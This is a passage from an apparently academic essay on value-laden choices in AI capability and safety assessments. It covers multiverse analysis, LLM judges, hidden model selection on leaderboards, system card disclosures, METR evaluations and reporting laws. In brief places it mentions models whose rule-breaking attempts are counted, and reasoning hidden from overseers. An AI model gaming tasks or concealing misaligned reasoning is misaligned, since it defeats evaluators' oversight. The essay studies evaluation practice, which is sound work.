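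Something similar happens with real data. Researchers have long argued over whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier than those with male names, and one multiverse analysis of the question has 1,728 variants. Rewolinski and colleagues found that whether to put storm damage on a logarithmic scale was the third most influential of seven choices. Only 0.1% of that influence was a consistent separate effect, and the rest depended on which other choices it was combined with. An analyst who ranked choices by their separate effects would have put it last and probably left it out of a short disclosure.

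The method would also catch the invented case in which a developer had to change three choices at once to reverse its verdict. Under DECIDE, the analyst tests each choice against all four combinations of the other two, and the verdict reverses in one of them.

The analyst can also use the maximum effect instead of the average to find choices that rarely matter but can do great damage. In a second invented example, Rewolinski and colleagues use twelve yes-or-no choices, which give 4,096 combinations. The last choice lowers accuracy by 30 points if six others are all set a certain way, and otherwise has no effect. This drop occurs in only 32 combinations. Of the twelve choices, the last has the least influence on average but the most in the worst case. Ranking by the average or the worst case is itself a value-laden choice, and someone who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm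 has reason to look at both.

DECIDE cannot rank choices that nobody listed. The analyst also needs results for different combinations of those choices, which may be expensive to produce for AI assessments. Rescoring old attempts costs almost nothing, but testing more elicitation means running the model again. Developers may therefore learn a lot about their scoring rules and little about their elicitation, even if elicitation matters more.

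### AI agents as analysts and readers

Bertran and colleagues made the many-teams design much cheaper by replacing the teams with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, then ran a full analysis and wrote a report. The researchers used four language models and three datasets, including the football data and a METR trial of AI coding assistance. Another AI system checked the work for serious flaws, and 3,303 of the 4,946 runs passed. The agents disagreed much as human teams do. On a question about television news and political views, the estimates from runs that passed ranged from negative to positive.

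The researchers also varied the agents' instructions. Merely telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. But some agents were told to search for supporting evidence, and the most eager of these supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the most sceptical agents, depending on the dataset. The check narrowed this gap but did not remove it. Bertran and colleagues therefore want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to disclose the exact prompts, along with the code and data.

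Agents can also test whether a disclosure is complete. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had not described made little difference. A developer could run the same test on the methods section of a system card, at least for the analysis of its test results. A wide spread in the agents' estimates would show that the section left out something important.

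A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because the agents may all fill the gaps in the same way. If each of 20 independent analysts has a 10% chance of questioning a certain default, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the 20 are copies of one model with the same habits, the chance could stay close to 10%. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that language models may share blind spots from their training data, but their design offers limited protection because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked all the runs, including those in which it had been the analyst.

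Balaji and colleagues used AI to read finished analyses instead of producing new ones. In their system, ForkSCOPE, a language model marks every passage of an analyst's code that carries out a decision, then looks for the sentences in the written report that describe it. It merges decisions that amount to the same thing and groups options that one analysis could not combine. The researchers review the uncertain cases. They obtained 317 decision points with 777 options from 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 by human teams, for \$804, or less than \$4 per analysis.

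ForkSCOPE had no preset list of choices to look for, whereas Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' choices into categories fixed beforehand. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the most common decision points in their own map had no counterpart in those categories, although more than half of the analyses had reached some of the unmatched points. Breznau's organisers worked out their categories after the teams had finished, but any classification can miss choices that do not fit it.

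ForkSCOPE also gives a rough measure of how explicitly analysts state their decisions. About 7–9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the written report. Many others must have been hard to identify from the text, since reading the reports alone recovered only about 64% of the AI agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. These figures depend on which model does the reading. The share of unstated decisions roughly doubled when the researchers switched from one Claude model to another, and they do not know which reading is closer to the truth.

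The risk of shared blind spots is high here too, because Claude models helped to write ForkSCOPE and did the reading, and a Claude model had produced all the AI analyses. Adding the human analyses changed the map only moderately, which is encouraging, but there were only 19 of them. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the process from scratch, all 40 decision points that occurred in more than ten analyses came out the same, while the rare ones varied. Three of the researchers also judged samples of the results by hand and found that some decision points combined choices that should have been separate.

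### Judge settings and hidden model selection

Researchers have begun to measure how much such choices matter in evaluations of AI models. Many evaluations use a language model as a judge because people cannot read thousands of answers. Whoever sets up the judge must choose its criteria, its instructions and the form of its verdict. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested these choices on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. She kept two models' answers fixed and had GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, decide which answer to each prompt was better. Three choices with two options each gave eight versions of the judge, and she ran each version at least twice.

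The repeat runs are the most important part of the design. When rerun with the same settings, the judge gave a different outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. A researcher who changed the criteria and saw 27% of outcomes change might attribute those changes to the criteria, although most of them would have happened anyway. Yorke therefore subtracts the rate of change between identical runs, averaged over the two versions she is comparing.

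| Change to the judge | Change in total score (0–100) | Outcomes that changed | Expected from reruns | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as help with coding | +0.47 | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 points |
| Give only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 points |

Most of these changes do not show in the total score. Between the first two runs of the standard judge, 56 prompts moved in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Across the eight versions of the GPT-4.1 judge, only about a quarter of the prompts had the same outcome in every run.

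This inconsistency is tolerable when comparing two models overall, but it matters more in a safety review, where a judge may decide whether a particular answer is dangerous. Newer judges may be more consistent than GPT-4.1, and a developer can check by running its own judge twice. In Yorke's comparison, judges from different companies agreed with each other less than GPT-4.1 agreed with itself. This suggests that using models from several companies could partly remedy shared blind spots and might help a developer find more hidden choices.

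Another choice can stay completely invisible. Before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform and published the best, according to research that Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If the 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score would on average exceed the true ability by about

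$$2\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the variants' errors. Independent errors inflate the score by $2\sigma$. If the variants are nearly identical, they make nearly the same errors, so picking the best one barely inflates the score.

The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, which would mean an inflation of about 0.6$\sigma$. But leaderboards often weight each test equally, regardless of its length. With equal weights, a test with 1,319 questions contributed 91% of the random error and another with 14,042 contributed 9%. The correlation was then 0.46, which would mean an inflation of about 1.5$\sigma$.

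Outsiders cannot know how many variants a developer tried, so for each assumed correlation, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a model's lead stopped being statistically convincing. For instance, a lead might remain convincing if there were no more than 17 variants with correlations of at least 0.56. The method does not estimate how many variants the developer actually tried, and it does not cover a developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its test scores.

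One analysis examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. Hidden selection was therefore a minor problem on that leaderboard compared with ordinary noise. It could still determine whether the other three claims held up. The claim that the third-place model is better than the fourth would lose its support if the developer had picked the third-place model from as few as three variants. Only the developer knows how many variants it tested, and it could disclose that number in one sentence.

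The same arithmetic applies in reverse to tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that ran such a test in several ways and reported the lowest score would make its model look safer than it is.

### Whose interests a choice affects

After finding an influential choice, an analyst still has to work out who gains and loses from it. The answer can affect the ranking, because DECIDE requires someone to say which outcome to measure.

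Suppose a hypothetical developer uses a test to decide how strict its biology filter should be. Switching to a stricter judge would block 300 more legitimate requests out of every 10,000 and stop one more dangerous request. Testing in more languages would block 20 more legitimate requests and stop five more dangerous ones. If an analyst measures the total number of errors, switching judges changes it by 299 and adding languages changes it by 15, so the choice of judge appears about 20 times as influential. If she counts only the dangerous requests that get through, adding languages has five times the effect of switching judges.

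She could combine the two kinds of error only by weighting them. If letting through one dangerous request is as bad as blocking 100 legitimate ones, the stricter judge does more harm than good, while the extra languages are clearly worthwhile. At a weight of 1,000, both changes are worthwhile. To choose a weight, she would need to know whether the 300 blocked requests are a small nuisance to many people or stop a few laboratories from studying infectious diseases, which she can't learn from the test results.

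Sometimes even the direction of a choice's effect depends on facts outside the analysis. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Suppose a developer compares each answer from a new model with one from an older model that it considers safe. The extra ties make a missed danger more likely if the developer treats a tie as a pass, and a false alarm more likely if it requires the new model to win. An analyst who doesn't know the developer's rule can report that the judge's instructions matter a great deal, but can't tell the public whether to worry about them.

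## How much can be disclosed

A developer that has found its value-laden choices, and knows which error each one makes more likely, still has to decide how much of this to publish. The philosopher Gregor Betz gives the most demanding answer. Where the evidence leaves several options open, he wants scientists to analyse as many as they can, report the result under each, and state any remaining uncertainty. Users of the results can then apply their own values.

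Betz is confident that this can work because scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. A toxicologist who is unsure whether a chemical causes cancer can report what follows from each acceptable error rate, or say only that nobody has ruled cancer out. Betz thinks such statements can be as secure as the claim that coal burns. But somebody also has to produce the full set of results and fit it into a document that people can read.

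### A million results

Twenty choices with two options each give

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

combinations. At 50 results to a page, they would fill almost 21,000 pages. Changing one choice at a time gives only 20 results besides the original, but it hides interactions. In the invented case where a verdict reversed only after three changes, all 20 results would have agreed with the original.

For the same effort, the developer could test 20 random combinations. If only those three choices matter, one combination in eight reverses the verdict, and the chance of finding at least one is $1-(7/8)^{20}$, or about 93%. If the verdict reversed only when seven choices were all set a certain way, the chance would fall to about one in seven, and the developer would need to test about 380 combinations to raise it to 95%.

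Sometimes two results are enough to show the full range. If each choice shifts the estimate in the same direction regardless of the others, the developer can run the assessment once with every choice set to avoid missed dangers and once with every choice set to avoid false alarms. The other 1,048,574 results must lie in between. The range may be too wide to be useful, though, as it was when METR varied only the scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the direction of one choice's effect depends on another choice, some results may fall outside the range.

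A developer could also publish a few complete assessments, each built around a different priority. One version of an AI assessment might suit readers who mainly fear an attack, and another those who mainly fear losing a research tool. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, similarly recommends that scientists advising on policy develop several policy packages that serve different social goals, without committing themselves to any of them. A few versions are far more readable than a million results, but somebody has to decide which priorities get a version.

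Hedging saves space too. The IPCC's guidance for its authors lists six levels of understanding and a kind of statement for each, from saying that a process is poorly understood to giving a full probability distribution. One weak sentence can therefore replace thousands of results. But a developer has to act as well as report. Anthropic could have written that Mythos 5.1 may or may not be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and nobody could have faulted the claim, but it would still have had to release the model with one set of safeguards.

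The arithmetic means that every real disclosure leaves something out. This doesn't refute Betz, who offers full disclosure as an ideal to aim for, but his proposal gives little help in deciding what to leave out.

### Overload and accumulation

Legislators have far more experience with disclosure than AI developers do, and much of it is discouraging. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred laws in California, Illinois and Michigan that make one party give another standard information before a decision, on matters ranging from mortgages to dog sales. They argue that such mandates rarely improve decisions, partly because each disclosure contains more than people can absorb. They cite a study in which about 1 in 1,000 people scrolled through the terms of an online contract before accepting it. Those who did typically spent 29 seconds on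 a page that averaged more than 2,000 words. A software company once promised \$1,000 in its licence agreement to anyone who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

Better explanations have only a limited effect. In another study they cite, researchers wrote to patients about how health plans pay doctors, then phoned them to repeat the information and quiz them on it. The patients learned a good deal, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

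Ben-Shahar and Schneider call their second problem accumulation. Even a good disclosure competes with all the others for the same person's attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) gives the example of a US consumer agency that redesigned a mortgage form. The new version tested well, but at an actual closing it is one of at least 50 forms that borrowers receive. Together the forms can easily exceed 100 pages, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total.

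Critics accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion that legislators should give up on mandatory disclosure. In The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), Troy Paredes calls disclosure powerful but denies that more of it is always better. Another reviewer there thinks Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many cases where mandates seem to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, wants regulators to test which disclosures work instead of presuming that they fail. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that simple information can help. Los Angeles restaurants must display a hygiene grade in the window, and the grades seem to have influenced customers and made restaurants cleaner.

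The best defense of AI disclosures may be that, as with the hygiene grades, most people never need to read the underlying document. An inspector examines the kitchen and gives the public a single letter grade. Diners who ignore the grade still benefit if enough others pay attention to it. A system card could work similarly if specialists read it closely and pass on what matters.

### Where the choices are in a system card

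Someone has to read what is disclosed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 212 pages, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). In April, Anthropic published 232 pages on Claude Opus 4.7 and, as Root.cz's *Anhropic poslal svoji AI k psychiatrovi* reported, 244 on Claude Mythos Preview. The next card, published in May, has another 244 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. These four cards, published within about four months, total 932 pages and would take about 31 hours to read at two minutes a page.

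OpenAI's system cards can be much shorter than Anthropic's. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives a combined length of 244 pages for the two models' cards. About 212 of those are for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves about 32 for GPT-5.3-Codex. A short card is easier to read but has less room to state value choices and the reasons for them, so page counts are weak evidence of which developer is more open.

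Where the choices appear matters more. Some are easy to find. In the summary at the front of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and that its classifiers will therefore block some of users' harmless requests. Anthropic accepts more false alarms to avoid missing an attack, but it doesn't say how many harmless requests it expects to block.

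Other prominent choices hardly matter. The changelog on page 2 of the Opus 4.6 card includes corrections to scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic had found three more cases in which a single copy of the model got the right answer in an unintended way. It marked them wrong without running them again, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several copies working together, it found 11 such cases, removed the leaked answers and ran the problems again. Eight were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the second score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. The choice of how to treat these cases depends on values only in a very minor way, if at all.

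A changelog can also record more important changes. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test questions, and replaced the public test scores in its chart with scores on questions it had not used for training. Readers who had downloaded the first version would have had to check for a new one to learn this.

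The most consequential choice behind these cards may be one that Anthropic made in its separate safety policy. The policy had described the threat from novel weapons in terms of a model that significantly helps attackers. By the time Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic had narrowed this to a model that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. According to thezvi, Anthropic correctly presented the change as a revision in the new policy but called it a clarification in the system card. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters. Under the old description, Anthropic's June verdict on Mythos 5 would probably have gone the other way.

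thezvi had missed the policy update until he read about it in the card. Most of his own readers presumably learned of it from him, so this is a case of an intermediary doing what the reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider requires. He did the same in February when thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, pointed out that Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out a high level of AI research ability and had relied on a survey of its employees instead.

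Ben-Shahar doubts that intermediaries make mandated disclosure work. He thinks reliable ones mostly replace it and don't need it. That may be true of restaurant critics, who can try the food themselves. Outsiders can test a released model too, but testing can't show them whether its developer surveyed the staff or how long it spent on elicitation. They depend on the developer to disclose such things, but this doesn't necessarily take a law, since developers published system cards before any law required them to.

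Intermediaries also have to simplify, and they can leave out value choices when they do. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, condensed system cards into a set of trading cards. Visitors to the resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, can compare models, assess the safety evidence and look for gaps in what developers report. Campsie and colleagues warn that developers often test different things, and that even results on the same benchmark may come from different versions, tools or settings. Putting two such scores side by side can hide these differences, which a careful reader of the full cards would notice.

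A popular summary can also change the behaviour it measures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research finding that when American hospitals had to publish report cards, providers became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, who would have hurt their results. Another study found that nursing homes shifted effort towards the aspects of care that their ratings counted. A developer that expects everyone to look at one safety score might similarly work on that score and neglect hazards it doesn't cover.

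### Choosing which choices to disclose

Someone has to select the choices that go into the short version, whether the developer or an intermediary writes it. *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016) discusses an exchange in which the philosopher Joyce Havstad raised a related worry. If inductive risk affects almost every decision to accept a hypothesis, pointing this out doesn't help identify which decisions need a debate about values.

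Ben-Shahar and Schneider show how hard it can be to choose what to disclose with a list of 26 possible side effects of aspirin, from nausea to a life-threatening allergic reaction. A doctor with a few minutes has to decide whether to mention the most likely effects or the most serious. The most likely matter more to a patient who wants to feel well next week, and the most serious to one who wants above all to avoid dying, so medical facts alone cannot settle the choice. American research ethics boards, which decide what researchers must tell volunteers, reach very different conclusions about the same study even though they have no stake in the outcome.

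Deciding which choices in an AI assessment are "material" requires a view about which effects matter. That decision is itself a value choice, so it seems to need its own disclosure, as does the decision about what to say in that disclosure, and so on. The regress would be vicious if readers couldn't use the first disclosure until they had all the others.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests that value choices in complex technical assessments can be disclosed. In November 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and then looked for ways it might have badly underestimated the model.

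| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out 7 tasks with apparent flaws | 3 h 28 min |
| Count rule-breaking attempts as successes | about 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min |

None of these changes affected METR's conclusion, because it judged that even a horizon approaching 20 hours would be too short for the dangers it was considering. It had selected alternatives mainly because they might reveal a missed danger. A reader who worries more about false alarms would want a different list, perhaps one with easier human comparisons or stricter scoring. But METR stated what it was looking for, and readers can take that into account without knowing why it cared more about underestimates. Each step of the regress leaves less to disclose, from dozens of choices to one rule for selecting them and then perhaps a sentence on the reason for the rule.

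A disclosure rule works only if it specifies which choices must be disclosed. A developer that promises to disclose "all material choices" still decides for itself which choices are material. A better rule would be to disclose any choice that could change the verdict. The verdict is already public, so the developer can't pick whichever outcome makes its choices look harmless.

A disclosure rule still needs careful wording. Suppose the developer of the invented model, which solved 10 fewer tasks than the experts' average, made 20 choices, and the alternative to each would have narrowed the gap by one task. No single change reverses the verdict, so a rule about single changes would require no disclosure. Any ten changes together do reverse it, so a rule about combinations would cover all 20 choices. The developer could truthfully say that no single choice decided the verdict, even though about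 59% of the 1,048,576 possible combinations give the opposite verdict, "dangerous".

In a case like this, the share of combinations that reverse the verdict is more informative than any list. The share treats all combinations as equally reasonable, an assumption the developer can state briefly. When a few choices dominate, as in the case with three changes, a list is more useful. A workable rule would require both, and the developer could estimate the share from a few hundred random combinations.

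A rule based on the verdict also misses choices that affect people without changing the verdict. The safety margin for Fable 5.1 doesn't affect whether the model crosses a capability threshold, but it determines which security researchers get refused. So the rule should also cover choices that would change the safeguards. Developers often don't know what an alternative would have done, so the rule needs a default for cases of doubt. Requiring disclosure unless the developer can show that the choice made no difference would produce longer lists, but requiring it only when the developer knows of an effect would reward developers for not investigating.

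With those additions, a stated rule for what to disclose seems to limit the regress well enough. The selection still cannot be neutral, but people can argue about one rule instead of many separate omissions. Enforcement is harder, because only the developer knows what it left out.

### What developers hold back

Leaving out details sometimes protects the public, because explaining exactly why a model's plan for a weapon would fail also shows readers how to fix it. A developer can usually describe its value-laden choices without such details. Anthropic named the four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below its threshold but did not publish the plans in which they appeared. Readers can debate whether those are the right weaknesses to count, but they have to take Anthropic's word that the model has them.

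Trade secrets cause more trouble because they can include the grounds for a key assumption. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later. It extended the past trend, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models about 60 days before release, and got a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Its final upper bound was 20 hours, which it justified partly with confidential information from OpenAI. Readers who think 60 days is too short can try a longer period, but nobody outside the two organisations can judge how well the confidential information supports the 20 hours.

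METR handled this about as well as it could. It listed its main assumptions next to the assurances from OpenAI that supported them. For example, OpenAI said it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified these statements. A reader who distrusts OpenAI therefore knows which parts of the argument to discount, even without the underlying facts.

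Contracts can also limit what an outside assessor says. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note on its independence, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it may freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seven months earlier, included almost the same note.

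Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this right, and METR has good reasons to accept it. Without some protection for its secrets, OpenAI would probably have shared less, and METR would have known less about the model's reasoning and incidents inside the company. METR calls the arrangement an excellent step forward. Still, a right to block can affect what people learn even if nobody invokes it. An assessor that wants access to the next model has some reason to avoid conclusions that would start a dispute. Readers also can't tell how OpenAI would have responded to a more worrying report.

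METR disclosed the contract terms, which readers could not have worked out from its results. Its note is a few short paragraphs long and reveals no secrets. Any developer or assessor could publish the same information: what kind of material it left out, who decided to leave it out, and whether that material supports the verdict or counts against it. Disclosing the last of these may sometimes reveal too much, in which case a developer can say so.

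### What reporting rules ask for

Several standards and laws now specify what AI developers should report, mostly about methods and results. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It calls for developers to describe how a test relates to a threat, how they scored it, how much elicitation they did and which human baseline they used. Value-laden choices occur in these areas, so a developer that followed STREAM would reveal many of them. STREAM also calls for developers to state what results would have overturned their conclusion, which comes close to stating where they put the burden of proof.

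The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and the use of their models. Companies score higher on an index like this by publishing facts, but it is less suited to showing whether a reader could tell how the verdict depends on those facts.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.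 METR's note does something similar for contract terms.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring a value judgment. Developers that sign its safety chapter have to justify to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margin they allowed. They can't justify this from test results alone. But the full justification goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

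None of the four requires a developer to state which kind of error it preferred to risk, or what verdict other reasonable choices would have produced. A developer could meet all four and readers still couldn't tell that a different threshold or scoring rule would have reversed its conclusion. Regulators could fill this gap by requiring one page per verdict that lists the choices that could have changed it, the estimated share of combinations of those choices that would reverse it, and the kinds of evidence the developer withheld.

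Such a page would be worth testing on the officials and specialists who would use it, as Bubb recommends for disclosures in general. It would also need a firm length limit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that simple disclosures tend to grow, because each new scandal gives legislators a reason to add something. Their example is American food labels, where the nutrition facts increasingly share space with allergy warnings and the food's origin.

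## What readers can do with a disclosure

Suppose a developer publishes one page listing the choices that could have changed its verdict, and a reader finds one she would have made differently. With only the page, she could give the verdict less weight or refuse to rely on it. She could also recompute it with the choice she prefers, if she has the data and some skill, or pay for another study, if she has the money and access to the model. She could object and ask the developer to reconsider, but that achieves little unless somebody has to answer the objection.

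### Choices a reader can undo

What readers can do with a disclosure depends largely on whether the value choice is user-assessable, meaning that they can adjust the published result for it afterwards, or fixed. Schroeder illustrates the difference in *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?* with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which health economists use to measure how much health a disease or accident takes away. For deaths, the basic count is the number of years the victims lost. If people live to 80 and a car crash kills a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old, the crash accounts for 50 + 40 = 90 DALYs.

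The Global Burden of Disease Study, the best-known use of DALYs, originally adjusted this count to reflect three value judgments. It discounted future years by 3% a year. It gave extra weight to years between ages 9 and 54. It also assumed the same remaining life expectancy for all women who died at a given age, wherever they lived, because otherwise a 40-year-old woman's death in Kigali would count for less than one in Paris.

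A reader can add or remove the discounting if she knows how old the victims were. At a discount rate of $r$, a death that costs $L$ years counts as

$$\frac{1-e^{-rL}}{r}$$

years. At 3%, the crash costs about 25.9 + 23.3 = 49.2 DALYs instead of 90.

Life expectancy is much harder to adjust. Suppose a disease kills ten 40-year-olds and the study counts 40 lost years for each, or 400 in total. If people of that age in the victims' country typically live another 28 years, the disease took 280 years from them. But a reader can't get from 400 to 280 without knowing where the victims lived and how long people there survive. In 2004 two specialists, Trude Arnesen and Lydia Kapiriri, worked out how much the study's value choices on discounting and age weights affected its results, but they lacked the underlying data to do the same for life expectancy.

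Schroeder concludes that economists can often leave user-assessable choices to policymakers but have to take a position on fixed ones, because whatever they choose will affect the policy. The distinction is a matter of degree and depends on the reader and the published data as well as the choice. Someone with the study's full records could have changed the life expectancies. An assessor can therefore make some fixed choices user-assessable by releasing more data, as METR did for its choice of curve.

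### When a disclosure is only a warning

The distinction matters for a common argument that openness about values earns trust. After scientists disagreed about how the European Commission should regulate hormone-disrupting chemicals, Elliott and Resnik proposed principles for communicating research to policymakers in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014). They wanted scientists to be as open as possible about how values and interests may have influenced their work.

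Schroeder objects in *Democratic Values* that learning about an influence usually lowers a reader's trust unless she can trace its effect on the result. She can sometimes do this, as when a researcher classifies non-consensual kissing as sexual assault rather than sexual misconduct. The reader can see the alternative and may be able to move the cases from one total to the other. But she is unlikely to be able to trace a choice inside a complex statistical calculation, or ten choices that affect one another. In such cases, Schroeder thinks a disclosure is little more than a warning, and often a reason to distrust the result.

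For Elliott, even a warning is useful, because it lets a reader opt out. How useful it is depends on whether she knows which way the value pushed the result. In the invented virus test, dangerous models score 70 on average and harmless ones 50. If half of all models are dangerous, the same verdict means very different things under different pass marks:

| Pass mark | Chance the model is dangerous after a "safe" verdict | Chance after a "dangerous" verdict |
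|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 66% |
| 60 | 16% | 84% |
| 70 | 34% | 96% |

Suppose a reader knows only that the developer set a high threshold for a "dangerous" verdict to spare its customers needless restrictions. She can't tell whether a "safe" verdict leaves a 16% or a 34% chance of danger. But she knows that it should reassure her less than the same verdict from a more cautious developer, and that she should take a "dangerous" verdict more seriously. If the developer had said only that "value judgments influenced this assessment", she might have wrongly discounted the "dangerous" verdict too. So a disclosure is useful if it gives the direction of the influence, though Schroeder is right about disclosures that don't.

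Opting out has a more serious limit when the assessment concerns a danger to other people. Someone who rejects a developer's tolerance for missed dangers can ignore its conclusion and cancel her subscription, but that won't protect her if someone else uses the model in an attack.

In papers from 2013 and 2018, Daniel McKaughan and Elliott described a more ambitious use of disclosure, which they call backtracking. They would allow scientists to frame results in ways that reflect values, provided readers can see how those values influenced the presentation and how other values would change the interpretation. Readers can sometimes backtrack with AI assessments. For example, a reader who considers significant help to attackers bad enough can set aside Anthropic's framing of Mythos 5 and reach the opposite verdict.

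Schroeder accepts backtracking for user-assessable values but thinks it fails for fixed ones, where even other experts may be unable to retrace the steps. The Mythos 5.1 card seems to support his view, since readers can apply a different threshold to the experts' ratings but can't redo the ratings with the final model. In general, choices made closer to the final verdict are easier to undo.

### Readers rarely look for alternatives themselves

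Readers may go years without examining a value choice that they have the means to assess. In 1996 the Global Burden of Disease Study announced that psychiatric conditions accounted for almost 11% of the world's disease burden, and many others relied on its conclusions about mental illness. Without discounting and age weights, the share falls from 10.5% to 5.6%. The study published that analysis but did not qualify its headline claim. More than 20 years later, Schroeder believed he was the first to draw attention to the difference.

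He doubts that appendices and online calculators can solve this problem, because most decision-makers will use whichever result the assessor presents as the main one. Showing the alternatives next to the main result may work better. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each participant considered two questions, one about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and the other about fights between capuchin monkeys. For one question, the researchers showed them a single analysis, chosen because its result was the highest or lowest of nine defensible ones. For the other, they showed them either three analyses or all nine. The researchers described every analysis as the work of an AI system.

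Participants gave an estimate before and after seeing the results. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards a result they saw:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{result shown} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Somebody who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. Participants gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight when they also saw alternatives, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the results and rated the task about 0.7 points more complex on a nine-point scale. Seeing nine analyses seemed to help a little more than seeing three, but the sample was too small to be sure.

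When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change, such as a different statistical model. Another ten wanted to make that kind of change but did not say which. This is discouraging for assessors whose disclosures only name their choices. Most readers can't act on "We used a logistic curve" unless the assessor also says what another curve would have shown.

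Seeing the alternatives made participants hardly any less certain. It mostly moved their best estimates towards the middle. A reader who sees that a model's time horizon could be 5, 8 or 12 hours may similarly conclude that it is 8, when they should conclude that nobody knows. One participant chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed. The benefit of showing alternatives is also likely to be smaller in practice, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared them with the most misleading single result available, and an ordinary headline figure would usually be less extreme.

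### What different readers of an AI assessment need

The participants in that study all had the same task, but people read AI assessments for different reasons. Suppose a developer reports that it spent two days on elicitation and that its model solved 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, which is below the developer's threshold.

An independent researcher who has neither the model nor the private tasks can still learn a lot from the result of each attempt. A model that averages 40% over five attempts at each task may have solved 40% of the tasks every time and the rest never, or it may have had a 40% chance on every task. An attacker who can make five attempts and recognise a success would solve 40% of the tasks in the first case and $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%, in the second. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs a table of passes and fails by task, plus a note of any attempts that broke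 the rules. The developer can publish both without revealing the tasks, but the researcher still couldn't find out what more elicitation would have achieved.

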